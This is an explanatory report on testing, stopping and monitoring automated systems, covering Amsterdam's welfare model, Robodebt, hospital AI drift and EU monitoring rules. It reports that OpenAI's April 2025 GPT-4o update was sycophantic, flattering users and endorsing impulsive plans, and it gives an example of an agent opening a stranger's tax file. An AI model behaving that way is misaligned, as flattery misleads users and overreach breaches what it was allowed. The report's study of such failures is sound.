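The alderman was right to put the burden of proof on the system. As with a non-inferiority test, a pilot that leaves the question open should not count as a pass. But no test can meet a standard of certainty, and the caseworkers did not meet it either. A numerical threshold would have made the decision less dependent on him. For example, the city could have announced that it would stop unless the data ruled out a gap of more than 25% between men and women. It would then have learned before the pilot that 1,600 applications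 were too few.

The city had projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year, which gave Groot Wassink a reason to continue. But after the childcare scandal, using a biased algorithm was riskier for him than cancelling it. He told the council that other parties would rightly have criticised him for continuing. The caseworkers were still in their jobs, so the old process could resume at once.

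### Whether the project should have begun

Defenders of Smart Check consider it a success for staged testing. The city found a fault in the model during a consequence-free test, tried to repair it, found in a small pilot that the repair had failed, and stopped before using the model to screen every applicant for years. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city had set out to see whether the model would work, not to make it work no matter what.

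The Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups, first heard about the model in late 2021. In March 2022 it advised the city not to go ahead with the experiment. It argued that processing everyone's personal data to find fraud was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed age and some other variables in response, but continued the project. Hans de Zwart, a researcher who advised the city, later warned that reweighting by nationality might still leave migrant women, or migrant women in certain districts, worse off. In November 2023 he too recommended ending the project, partly because nobody had shown that the city needed the model.

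A pilot with enough applicants could have tested de Zwart's warning about migrant women, but it could not have resolved the Participation Council's objection, because the council's members would have considered the data processing disproportionate at any error rate. Better safeguards might not have persuaded them either. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study in which offering a right of appeal raised benefit recipients' trust in AI only slightly. A city has to settle such an objection politically before it builds anything. Amsterdam's elected council learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start, after years of development.

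The bill was an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. Council member Elisabeth IJmker recalled discussing with a colleague what else the money could have paid for, such as more staff to contact people in person. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply.

Both readings are partly right. The stages worked as a test of the model, although the city could have spared 1,600 applicants by first running the reweighted model on new applications without acting on its output, as the Toronto team did after repairing its kidney model. The decision to build the model was less sound, because the city treated the Participation Council's objection to the whole idea as advice on which variables to use.

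Stopping also had a drawback. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that the city had gone back to a process that its own analysis had found to be biased. The city promised a report on bias among caseworkers but has postponed it several times. If the city held caseworkers to the alderman's standard, it would have to change their work as well.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, encouraged their anger and endorsed impulsive plans. OpenAI had a clear signal of the problem before the release, but the people who noticed it could not block the launch. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed the company's checks.

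1. Automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and other behaviour generally looked good. None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy.
2. Safety tests looked mostly for direct harm by malicious users.
3. Staff experts who talked with the model had mixed views, and some felt that it was "slightly off".
4. In an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their responses with everyone else's, users liked it.

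OpenAI launched the update, which users had favoured in testing, despite its experts' unease. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that the experts' objection was more definite than the company's account suggests. Members of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel to discuss sycophancy. The update did better in the A/B test partly because people who had it were more likely to come back each day.

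A larger A/B test would not have helped. Training had rewarded answers that users gave a thumbs-up, and people often approve of flattery. The test also measured whether users liked the result, so adding participants would only have made that measurement more precise.

The release had almost no stages. OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday the problem was obvious, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. The full rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If the company had paused at 5% of them for a few days, about 25 million people would have had the update, more than enough to generate the same complaints.

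Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the older version, from late March, was also sycophantic, although OpenAI described its answers as more balanced. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written publicly that the last couple of updates were "too sycophant-y". OpenAI kept the March version because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. An organisation that plans to roll back a system therefore has to test the earlier version for the same fault.

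OpenAI promised several changes:

- Problems with behaviour, such as deception or an unreliable personality, can block a launch even when the A/B results look good.
- Hands-on testing by experts counts for more in the final decision.
- Launch tests include sycophancy, and the company will improve its automated and A/B tests.
- Some updates go first to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.
- The company announces even subtle updates and explains their known limitations.

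The first of these matters most, because it makes the experts' unease a reason to wait. But OpenAI set no threshold for it and kept the decision within the company, which earns more when people use ChatGPT more. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which outside researchers found safer for people in mental distress. Two months later, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

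### Stopping because a system is not good enough

An organisation should also be able to end a pilot that has hurt nobody. Bruce (2026), in *The pilot we killed*, reports that Nebraska Medicine, an American hospital system, dropped an AI tool for its cancer registry after accuracy levelled off near 80%. A cancer registry is a database of diagnoses, tumour stages and treatments, which health authorities and researchers use to track the disease.

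How useful 80% is depends on whether staff can tell which entries are wrong. If the tool reliably marked its doubtful entries, staff could correct those and leave the rest. Otherwise, they would have to check every entry against the patient's file to find the one in five that needed correction, and much of the saving would disappear.

A tool whose accuracy has risen from 60% to 70% to 80% may deserve another round of work, while one that has stayed at 80% through several rounds probably needs a different approach. Trial statisticians use a futility rule for such cases, which ends the trial once success has become very unlikely. A hospital could decide at the start to stop the project if accuracy is below 95% and two successive versions have each added less than one percentage point. Without such a rule, a harmless but mediocre pilot can go on indefinitely, because no single result is bad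 enough to end it.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple arithmetic rather than machine learning, but it also automated welfare decisions and expanded from a pilot. It ran for about four years, even though government lawyers had identified its central fault before it began.

The scheme was designed to find people who had under-reported their wages while on benefits. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered whole years, so the system divided the annual figure by 26. Suppose a student earned $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then lost the job and spent the other 13 on benefits, truthfully reporting no income. The tax records would show $26,000, which averages $1,000 a fortnight, so the system would treat the student as having hidden $1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. Anyone who could not prove otherwise received a demand for repayment,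 and the scheme went back as far as the 2010–11 tax year.

Comparing the averages with the payslips of a hundred past recipients would have revealed this fault without a pilot. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) describes an official who worried in 2014 that the proposal was going ahead without any testing with "policy, legal or external stakeholders". A director shared the concern but felt too pressed for time to hold the proposal back. Lawyers advised the Department of Social Services in November 2014 that averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*.

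The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) traces what happened to the warning.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2015 | A cabinet committee approves the scheme. The proposal mentions neither averaging nor the legal problem |
| Later in 2015 | The pilot begins, and wider use follows |
| End of 2016 | Critics say publicly that the debts are inaccurate and possibly unlawful |
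| January 2017 | The Department of Human Services pauses the scheme to improve how recipients experience it |
| April 2017 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, finds the scheme consistent with the law, and it resumes |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advises that aspects of averaging do not comply with the law. The government ends the practice soon afterwards |

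The signal was strong and the threshold was clear, because a government may not collect debts unlawfully. The broadcaster SBS reported that a former official told the inquiry the early legal advice was "black and white". The scheme recovered more than $750 million from nearly 400,000 people before it ended. The government later cancelled the debts based on averaging and repaid the money.

Warning signs did not properly reach the people who could have stopped the scheme. The anti-corruption investigation found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues in 2015, while they were preparing the proposal for cabinet, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct. The Ombudsman gained nothing from the scheme and so had the independence that a stopping rule requires, but it relied on the department for information, which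 meant the department could deceive it. The pause in early 2017 did not help either, because the department used it to fix letters and procedures but did not change the averaging.

Neilson (2023) reports in *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* that the Department of Social Services' legal team sought advice in September 2017 to justify the continued use of averaging when others were questioning whether it was lawful.

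The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. It said that departments sending a proposal to ministers should include any legal advice on whether it needs new legislation. Departments should also document the assumptions behind expected savings, consult front-line staff, and have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman. The commission also proposed that a public body monitor and audit automated decisions. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the government has carried out the recommendations on budget proposals and on dealing with the Ombudsman.

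### Why stopping gets harder with time

People often continue a failing project because of what they have already spent on it. This sunk cost should not affect the decision, because the money is gone either way. Amsterdam's €535,000 was therefore not a reason to continue or to stop. Suppose 12 more months would have cost €200,000 and had a one in five chance of producing a model that saved the projected €2.4 million a year. The expected saving in the first year would be €480,000, so continuing would have made financial sense. The arguments against continuing are that the model would have sent some applicants to needless investigations in the meantime, and that the projected saving assumed the model would perform better than it did in the pilot.

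Political commitment is harder to set aside, because stopping creates new problems. A government that has budgeted for money it expects to recover has to find it elsewhere if it stops, and ministers have to explain why they defended the scheme. Robodebt was a budget measure, and the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme records that later budgets expanded it. Amsterdam had called Smart Check a pilot and did not yet rely on its savings. Organisations can stay free to stop a system by leaving its savings out of their budgets until it has passed its last gate.

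Users can become attached to a system too. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it withdrew GPT-4o, then restored it after some paying customers objected, saying they preferred its warmth and needed time to adapt. The company retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day (OpenAI, 2026).

Losing experienced staff can make stopping a system more harmful than continuing it. Suppose the welfare office has 20 caseworkers, who each decide 150 applications a month. Once the system handles most of the work, the office cuts them to five. A year later, reviewers find that the system wrongly refuses an extra 1% of the 3,000 monthly applicants, or 30 families a month. If the office switches it off, the five remaining caseworkers can decide only 750 applications a month, and the other 2,250 families have to wait. If hiring and training replacements takes six months,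 the queue grows to 13,500. A conscientious manager might well leave the system running. The eating disorders charity that closed its helpline before promoting Tessa had put itself in a similar position.

The office can avoid this by cutting staff more slowly than it widens use. It could also have caseworkers continue to decide a random fifth of all applications without the system. That would take four caseworkers, who would keep their skills and could train others. Their error rate would also give the office an up-to-date comparison for the system's. These four could not take over all the applications at once, so the office would also need an agreement with former staff or neighbouring offices for extra help. The office should subtract the cost of these measures from the expected savings before it decides to buy the system.

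## Monitoring after wide deployment

An organisation still needs its stopping rule after passing the last gate, because the evidence used at that gate becomes outdated as the applicant pool and the law change and suppliers update their software.

### What staff can measure, and how soon

The signals that arrive fastest usually have the loosest connection to harm. For the welfare office they look like this:

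| Signal | Example | When it arrives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Share of applications with unreadable payslips | Same day | Cases can change without any loss of accuracy |
| Outputs | Share of applicants refused | Same day | More refusals may be correct |
| Human overrides | Share of the system's drafts that caseworkers change | Days | The figure also falls when caseworkers stop checking |
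| Complaints and appeals | Appeals per 1,000 decisions | Weeks to months | Many people never complain |
| Final outcomes | Whether refused families qualified, or fell into debt | Months | The system's own decisions affect them |

Overrides are easy to record when the system writes a draft and a person finishes it. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, 100 physicians at a large hospital could start each reply from an AI draft or a blank page. They chose the draft for 58% of replies, and the researchers measured how much of its wording remained in the sent message. A hospital could track both figures every week. A sudden fall in either would be a warning, but a rise could come from automation bias as easily as from better drafts.

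Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) argue in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that many AI agent failures are visible only in the recorded sequence of reasoning, actions and results, not in the final output. For example, an agent might pay a family the right amount after opening a stranger's tax file. To catch such failures, someone has to read or search the records, which can exceed 100,000 tokens (roughly, word fragments) for a single long task.

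### From a signal to an alarm

Monthly figures always vary, so the office needs a rule for telling a real change from chance variation. The engineer Walter Shewhart devised the control chart for this purpose in the 1920s. It plots a measure over time against two limits, usually three standard deviations above and below the normal level.

Suppose the office makes 2,000 decisions a month and normally receives appeals against 5% of them, or 100. The standard deviation is √(2,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 9.7, so limits set three standard deviations from the mean are 71 and 129. A month with 140 appeals should be investigated, and so should a month with 60, because the online appeal form may have broken.

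The chart catches large, sudden changes well but small, lasting ones poorly. If appeals rose permanently to 110 a month, the chart would take about three years on average to raise an alarm. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) alarm is much faster because it adds up small excesses. Each month, the office subtracts 105 (halfway between the normal 100 and the 110 it wants to detect) from the number of appeals. It adds the result to a running total, resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative, and investigates once the total passes 45.

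| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 108 | 112 | 104 | 115 | 109 | 113 | 111 | 114 |
| Appeals minus 105 | 3 | 7 | −1 | 10 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 9 |
| Running total | 3 | 10 | 9 | 19 | 23 | 31 | 37 | **46** |

None of these months comes near the control chart's upper limit, but the running total triggers an alarm in month 8. The running total would take about nine months, on average, to detect a rise to 110. If nothing changed, either method would raise a false alarm about excess appeals about once in 60 years.

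That false-alarm rate applies to one chart. The office also needs charts for separate groups, because a total can hide a change in one group. If people who need an interpreter normally file five appeals a month and that number doubles, the total rises only from 100 to 105. But an office that ran 200 such charts would get a false alarm every three or four months. To reduce false alarms, it could set most charts to signal only large changes and let the few that matter most signal smaller ones.

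### Changes in the cases and changes in the link

Drift can take two forms, which need different repairs. In the first, the mix of cases changes while the right answer for each case stays the same. Suppose the system wrongly decides 1% of applications from people with steady wages and 5% of those from people with irregular work. If the share with irregular work grows from 20% to 50%, the overall error rate rises from 1.8% to 3%, although the system handles each kind of case as before. The office can detect this quickly by monitoring the inputs, and can send applications from people with irregular work to caseworkers until the developers have trained the system on more of them.

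In the second form, the link between inputs and outcomes changes. If parliament raises the income limit, a family the system would have correctly refused in December qualifies in January. The applications look the same as before, so monitoring inputs doesn't reveal the change. The office has to compare the system's decisions on recent cases with the correct answers. Training the system on more old cases would make the problem worse.

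Epic's sepsis model drifted when COVID-19 arrived, and its alerts per patient more than doubled. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, compared the three weeks before and after the first COVID-19 cases and found that daily alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. The University of Michigan's hospital switched the model off in April 2020 because of spurious alerts, according to Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*.

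Both forms of drift may have occurred. The cases changed because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. The link may also have changed, because COVID-19 can cause fever and rapid breathing, so a high score may no longer have meant what it did in 2019. Alert counts cannot distinguish between these explanations, but they were enough to justify switching the model off, since nurses had to respond to the alerts whatever their cause.

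Smaller changes in performance are harder to interpret. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of AI in hospitals, cites a tool for diagnosing COVID-19 whose AUC was about 0.70 over its first 19 weeks in use but varied between 0.66 and 0.74. Without limits set in advance, managers could disagree about whether the low point was a real decline or noise.

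### A Belgian hospital whose users stopped reporting

Many organisations rely on users to report mistakes, but these reports can quickly dwindle, as they did at Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels. The hospital added to its patient-record software an assistant that summarises files, finds test results and drafts notes, and staff can rate any answer. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes the assistant's expansion from 28 physicians to 1,028 users.

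| | Pilot | Routine use |
|---|---|---|
| Period | One month | Five months of 2025 |
| Users | 28 senior physicians | 1,028 physicians, nurses and students |
| Conversations | 482 | 14,910 |
| Ratings | 47 | 190 |
| Share of answers rated | 5.8% | Under 1% |
| Share of ratings that were negative | 47% | 53% |

At the pilot's rate, the larger group would have left nearly 1,200 ratings. Griot and colleagues attribute the drop to the pilot's volunteers, who were more enthusiastic than most staff and knew that researchers were watching. The two groups were mostly different people, so the figures do not show that individual physicians lost interest. Either way, the hospital had far more users and less feedback per thousand answers.

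More ratings would not have solved the problem, because people rate answers that stand out. In the pilot, one physician gave an answer a thumbs-up while commenting that it had misreported an eye operation. A physician also reported that the system had hallucinated a statement that palliative care was under consideration, but added that the statement was true and missing from the notes. Users are least likely to report plausible omissions, since they would have to know what was missing.

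The mix of questions also changed. Requests for possible diagnoses made up 25% of conversations in the pilot, while the closest category in routine use, clinical decision support, made up 11%. Souaid, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Use of a General-Purpose Large Language Model in Hospital Medicine*, found a similar shift from clinical reasoning towards documentation in a two-month pilot at the Mayo Clinic in the United States. The response rate to their surveys fell from 71% to 49% during the pilot. Only a few dozen people took part in the Mayo pilot, but both hospitals ended up with less feedback, and it covered a different mix of work than at the start.

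Griot and colleagues suggest two replacements: reading a systematic sample of conversations, and having a second model search for unsafe answers. A second model can read every conversation, but it may have the same weaknesses as the first, so people would also have to check a sample of its judgments.

### How much a sample can reveal

Suppose one in 1,000 of the welfare office's 2,000 monthly decisions is harmful, and reviewers check a random 5%. They read 100 decisions a month, or 1,200 a year. Even if they recognise every harmful decision they read, the chance that they see at least one in a year is

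1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 70%

Over that year the system makes about 24 harmful decisions. The chance of seeing one in the first month is under 10%.

| Share reviewed | Decisions read in a year | Harmful decisions seen, on average | Chance of seeing at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,200 | 1.2 | 70% |
| 10% | 2,400 | 2.4 | 91% |
| 20% | 4,800 | 4.8 | 99% |

Reviewers who recognise only half of the harmful decisions they see have a 45% chance at the 5% level. By the rule of three, the office would need 3,000 reviews that find no harmful decisions to rule out a rate above one in 1,000, which would take two and a half years.

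Detecting a rise in harmful decisions is even harder. Suppose the office investigates if reviewers find three or more harmful decisions in a year. At the original rate, there is a 12% chance of an investigation. If the rate doubles, the chance rises only to 43%, so the office would probably miss the doubling.

Reviewers can find many more harmful decisions with the same effort if they choose cases by risk. Suppose half of the harmful decisions fall among the 200 cases a month in which the system refused someone and reported low confidence. If reviewers take 80 of their 100 cases from this group and 20 at random from the rest, they find about five harmful decisions a year instead of 1.2, and the chance of finding at least one rises to 99%. They have to calculate an error rate for each group and weight the rates by the groups' true sizes, or the system will look far worse than it is. The 20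 random cases are the only protection against faults that nobody thought to look for.

### Why a working system hides its accuracy

Final outcomes seem the best check of all, but a system that people act on changes them. In the earlier example of a hospital alert, 200 of 10,000 patients had a condition, and the system flagged 160 of them along with 980 others. Suppose the condition leads to a crisis unless staff treat it, that they treat everyone the system flags, and that treatment prevents three crises in four. The records then show the following:

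- Of the 1,140 flagged patients, 40 have a crisis, so only 3.5% of alerts appear to have been right. The true figure is 14%.
- Of the 80 patients who have a crisis, the system flagged 40. Its sensitivity appears to be 50%, when it is really 80%.

When a system's warning leads to treatment that prevents the predicted harm, the warning looks like a false alarm in the records. The system therefore appears less accurate as treatment improves, and a manager might switch it off for that reason. Developers who retrain it on these records could do more damage, because the new version would learn that patients with the clearest warning signs usually turn out fine.

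One remedy is to hold out some patients at random. The system still scores them, but nobody sees the alerts, so the hospital can measure the system's accuracy from their outcomes. If the hospital held out 5%, or 500 patients, about ten would have the condition and the system would flag eight. Eight out of ten is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from 44% to 97%, so the estimate would be very imprecise. Withholding the alerts would also lead to about six crises that they would have prevented, which is hard to defend if the hospital has good evidence that its alerts save lives.

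The hospital could instead randomise alerts only for patients whose scores are near the threshold, where it is unclear whether an alert helps. This puts fewer people at risk and measures the effect of the alert itself, as a trial would. But the result applies only to patients near the threshold and does not show whether the system still finds the sickest patients.

Causal adjustment does not require withholding anything from anyone. Suppose staff act on 60% of alerts and ignore 40%. If the 456 ignored patients are typical of all those flagged, 64 of them have a crisis, and dividing by 0.4 gives the correct total of 160 for all flagged patients. But if staff mostly ignore alerts when a patient looks well, the ignored group is healthier than the rest and the estimate is too low. Records rarely show why staff ignored an alert, so adjusting for what is recorded removes only part of the error,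 as with clinicians' use of AI Consult.

The welfare office has an easier choice. The previous section proposed that caseworkers keep deciding a random fifth of applications without the system, to preserve their skills. If they do, the system can score those applications without showing caseworkers the results. The applicants still get an ordinary human decision, so they lose only whatever speed or accuracy the system adds. The cost to the office is mainly the wages of four caseworkers, which it already pays.

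### How many hospitals monitor at all

The best recent figures cover American hospitals. The review of hospital AI mentioned above cites a national sample in which 58.1% of hospitals monitored their systems after introducing them in 2024, and most of those had no way to detect drift continuously. *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, a paper on evaluating AI in health care, cites a study of 2,425 hospitals that use predictive models. 61% of the hospitals had tested the models' accuracy on their own patients, and 44% had tested for bias.

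These numbers probably overstate how much monitoring hospitals do, because the hospitals report on themselves. In one such survey, described in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, a hospital counts as monitoring if it says it monitors most or all of its predictive AI. A hospital could meet that standard by looking briefly at a dashboard once a year, but not by carefully monitoring its one dangerous model and ignoring three trivial ones.

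*Moving beyond the benchmarks* adds that rural hospitals, small "critical access" hospitals and those in deprived areas evaluate their models less often than well-resourced ones. They are held back by a lack of money and by having few decisions to review. A site that makes 200 decisions a month and reviews 5% of them has an 11% chance of seeing a one-in-1,000 harm in a year, compared with 70% for the welfare office. Detecting such a harm reliably requires combining results from many small sites, and the supplier is usually in the best position to do this.

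### When an update has to go back a stage

An update can suddenly change how a system behaves. Saint-Luc runs its own copy of the language model, so the model changes only when the hospital decides to update it. In the procedure Griot and colleagues describe, staff first test a new model on medical exam questions and the hospital's own standard tasks. A group of physicians, called "champions", then use it on real cases for a period that depends on the size of the change, and their feedback determines whether everyone gets it. The hospital also records which version produced each answer.

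This approach runs a small staged deployment for every update, which few organisations attempt. Its weakness is that it relies on champions, who are likely to be as unrepresentative as the pilot's volunteers. Exam questions are also a poor test for an assistant that mostly searches and summarises files. An organisation that rents a model over the internet has less control, so its contract should fix the version and require notice of changes. It can also run the same stored cases every week and investigate if the answers shift.

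How far back an update should go depends on which earlier evidence it makes obsolete.

| Change | Earliest stage to repeat |
|---|---|
| A repair that leaves the output on all stored test cases unchanged | None, but release it to a small share of users first |
| Retraining on newer records | Silent trial |
| Use in a new region or with a new group of people | Silent trial there |
| A lower alarm threshold | Human review of the cases that now trigger an alarm |
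| Less human checking of each decision | Supervised use, with the count of clean cases starting again |
| A new kind of output, such as composed answers instead of prewritten ones | Writing new hypotheses |

Tessa's update belonged in the last row, and its operator treated it more like the first.

American law lets makers of medical devices get some changes authorised in advance. A maker normally has to apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, it has been able to include a predetermined change control plan in its original application, and changes that follow an authorised plan don't need a new application. The FDA asks for three documents in its guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024): a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing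 and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The changes must keep the device within its intended use, so a tool that advises doctors could not become one that treats patients by itself.

Such a plan is a stage gate with acceptance criteria set before anyone knows the results, so the maker cannot quietly relax them. It suits retraining better than changes that affect how people respond, because the maker can use stored cases to check accuracy but not people's responses. The plan should compare each version with the original, as with the welfare office's margin.

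### Monitoring and incident duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act places monitoring duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many medical devices and systems that decide on public benefits. *Article 72 Post-market monitoring by providers and post-market monitoring plan* (Springlex, 2024) requires providers to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, in proportion to its risks, so waiting for complaints would not be enough.

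Article 73 covers serious incidents, such as a death, serious damage to someone's health or a breach of fundamental rights. The provider has to report an incident once it has established that the system caused it, or that this is reasonably likely. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* lists the latest dates, which run from when the provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident:

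| Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Widespread infringement, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |

A provider can send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, but may not alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause before telling the authorities. It is therefore important to keep an exact copy of the faulty version before a rollback. Organisations that use a system must inform its provider immediately. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the European Commission's draft guidance interprets this as within 24 hours. For medical devices, the AI Act's reporting duty covers only breaches of fundamental rights, because device law already covers injuries.

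Articles 72 and 73 kept the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026, but the main requirements for high-risk systems start later. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed those requirements to 2 December 2027 for uses such as welfare decisions, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The postponement covers only part of Chapter III, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* confirms, and Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists them as in force since 2 August 2026 for AI in regulated products.

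The two articles probably bind few providers yet, because the rules that define which systems are high-risk are in the postponed part. Systems already on the market when that part takes effect are exempt until their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A welfare office could therefore use a system bought in 2026 for almost four years before its provider has to meet these duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. The exemption also gives providers a reason to put off redesigning an old system, even one that needs it.

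Guidance is also late. The European Commission published draft guidance on incident reporting in September 2025, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reported in 2026 that the final version had still not been published. The amended Act gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance and a template for monitoring plans.

Even when both articles apply in full, incident reports will catch some harms much better than others. Somebody can report a death after a wrong prescription. But if a system's rate of wrongful refusals rises slowly from 2% to 3%, each one looks like an ordinary mistake, and no single case shows that the rate has changed. Only a provider that compares error rates over time will notice the increase, so Article 72's monitoring duty matters more for this kind of harm than Article 73's reporting duty.

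## Harms that staged testing misses

An organisation can run every stage carefully and still miss serious harm. Each stage involves a limited number of people for a limited time, under conditions that differ from later use, and staff record only the outcomes they thought of in advance. Larger pilots would reveal some of the missed harms, but others need a different kind of test.

### Small groups

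Suppose a stage includes 250 people and 5% of them, about 12, need an interpreter. If none of the 12 is harmed, the true rate of harm among people who need an interpreter could still be about 22%, because at that rate there is a 5% chance that all 12 would escape harm (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). The rule of three, which is accurate only for larger groups, gives 25%.

The overall figures would not reveal the problem either. If the system harms 10% of the people who need an interpreter and 1% of everyone else, the stage will produce 3.6 harms on average. If it harmed 1% of everyone, the average would be 2.5, which is too close to 3.6 for anyone to tell the two cases apart in a single stage.

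A good average can hide poor results for one group, even in a very large data set. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied about 4 million applications to employers that used pymetrics, a company whose algorithms assess job applicants by how they play online games. Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a hiring process deserves scrutiny if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate and the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Across all jobs, the algorithms recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The rate for Black applicants was 90% of the rate for white applicants, so the algorithms passed this test overall.

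However, the law applies to each job separately, and 10.6% of the individual positions the researchers tested failed the rule for Black applicants. About 26% of all applications from Black applicants went to those positions. The researchers could test only 772 of the 1,746 positions, because too few applicants for the others had stated their race.

The best remedy is to give a small group its own stage gate. To rule out a harm rate above 1% among people who need an interpreter, the welfare office needs to see about 300 of their cases without harm. With 2,000 applications a month, 100 of them from this group, that takes three months. The system could move to the next stage for everyone else while caseworkers kept checking every decision about these applicants. A small office would have to pool its cases with those of other offices.

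The office also has to choose the groups in advance. Wilder and Zhou warn that testing whether a system works better for some people than for others takes far more data than measuring its average effect, and easily produces false positives. If a group makes up 5% of a trial, detecting that the system affects it differently from everyone else takes about 21 times as many participants (1/(0.05 × 0.95)) as detecting an average effect of the same size. The office should therefore test a few groups that it has a specific reason to worry about, not every group in its records.

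### Loss of skill

Professionals who rely on a system may get worse at working without it. A pilot that measures only how well they work with the system cannot detect this decline, which may take months. The decline matters when the system fails or the organisation wants to roll it back.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspected growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the system arrived, and in 22.4% of the 648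 they did without it in the three months after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This was an observational study, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists. These patients may have differed from earlier ones in ways the records don't show. The fall was steepest at the centres that had started with the highest rates, which would also happen if those rates had been high partly by luck. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also cautioned against blaming AI alone.

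Two later studies found no such loss. One of them, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* by Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, followed doctors at a hospital in Yokohama for three years, with AI in half of the examination rooms. Detection without AI did not decline, and the doctors who had been good at finding adenomas improved. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the study, calls the result reassuring but notes that it comes from a single hospital and that the research team included developers of the system.

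*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) observed 13 doctors in Norway before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The study counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp (any growth on the bowel wall) of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
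|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first period and the last. But the confidence interval for the experienced doctors runs from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two, so the study does not exclude a substantial loss. Pedersen and colleagues also note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. People may pay less attention while they are used to having help, then recover once it is gone. This would fit both results, but nobody has tested it directly. Loss of skill is therefore plausible but unproven, and it may be temporary.

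The Polish data also raise a problem for randomised trials. Before the AI system arrived, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, the same doctors found them in 25.3% of colonoscopies with AI and 22.4% without it. A trial that compared only the last two figures would show a gain of almost 3 percentage points from AI. But if the system made the doctors worse at working without it, the trial's comparison group would no longer represent ordinary practice before AI.

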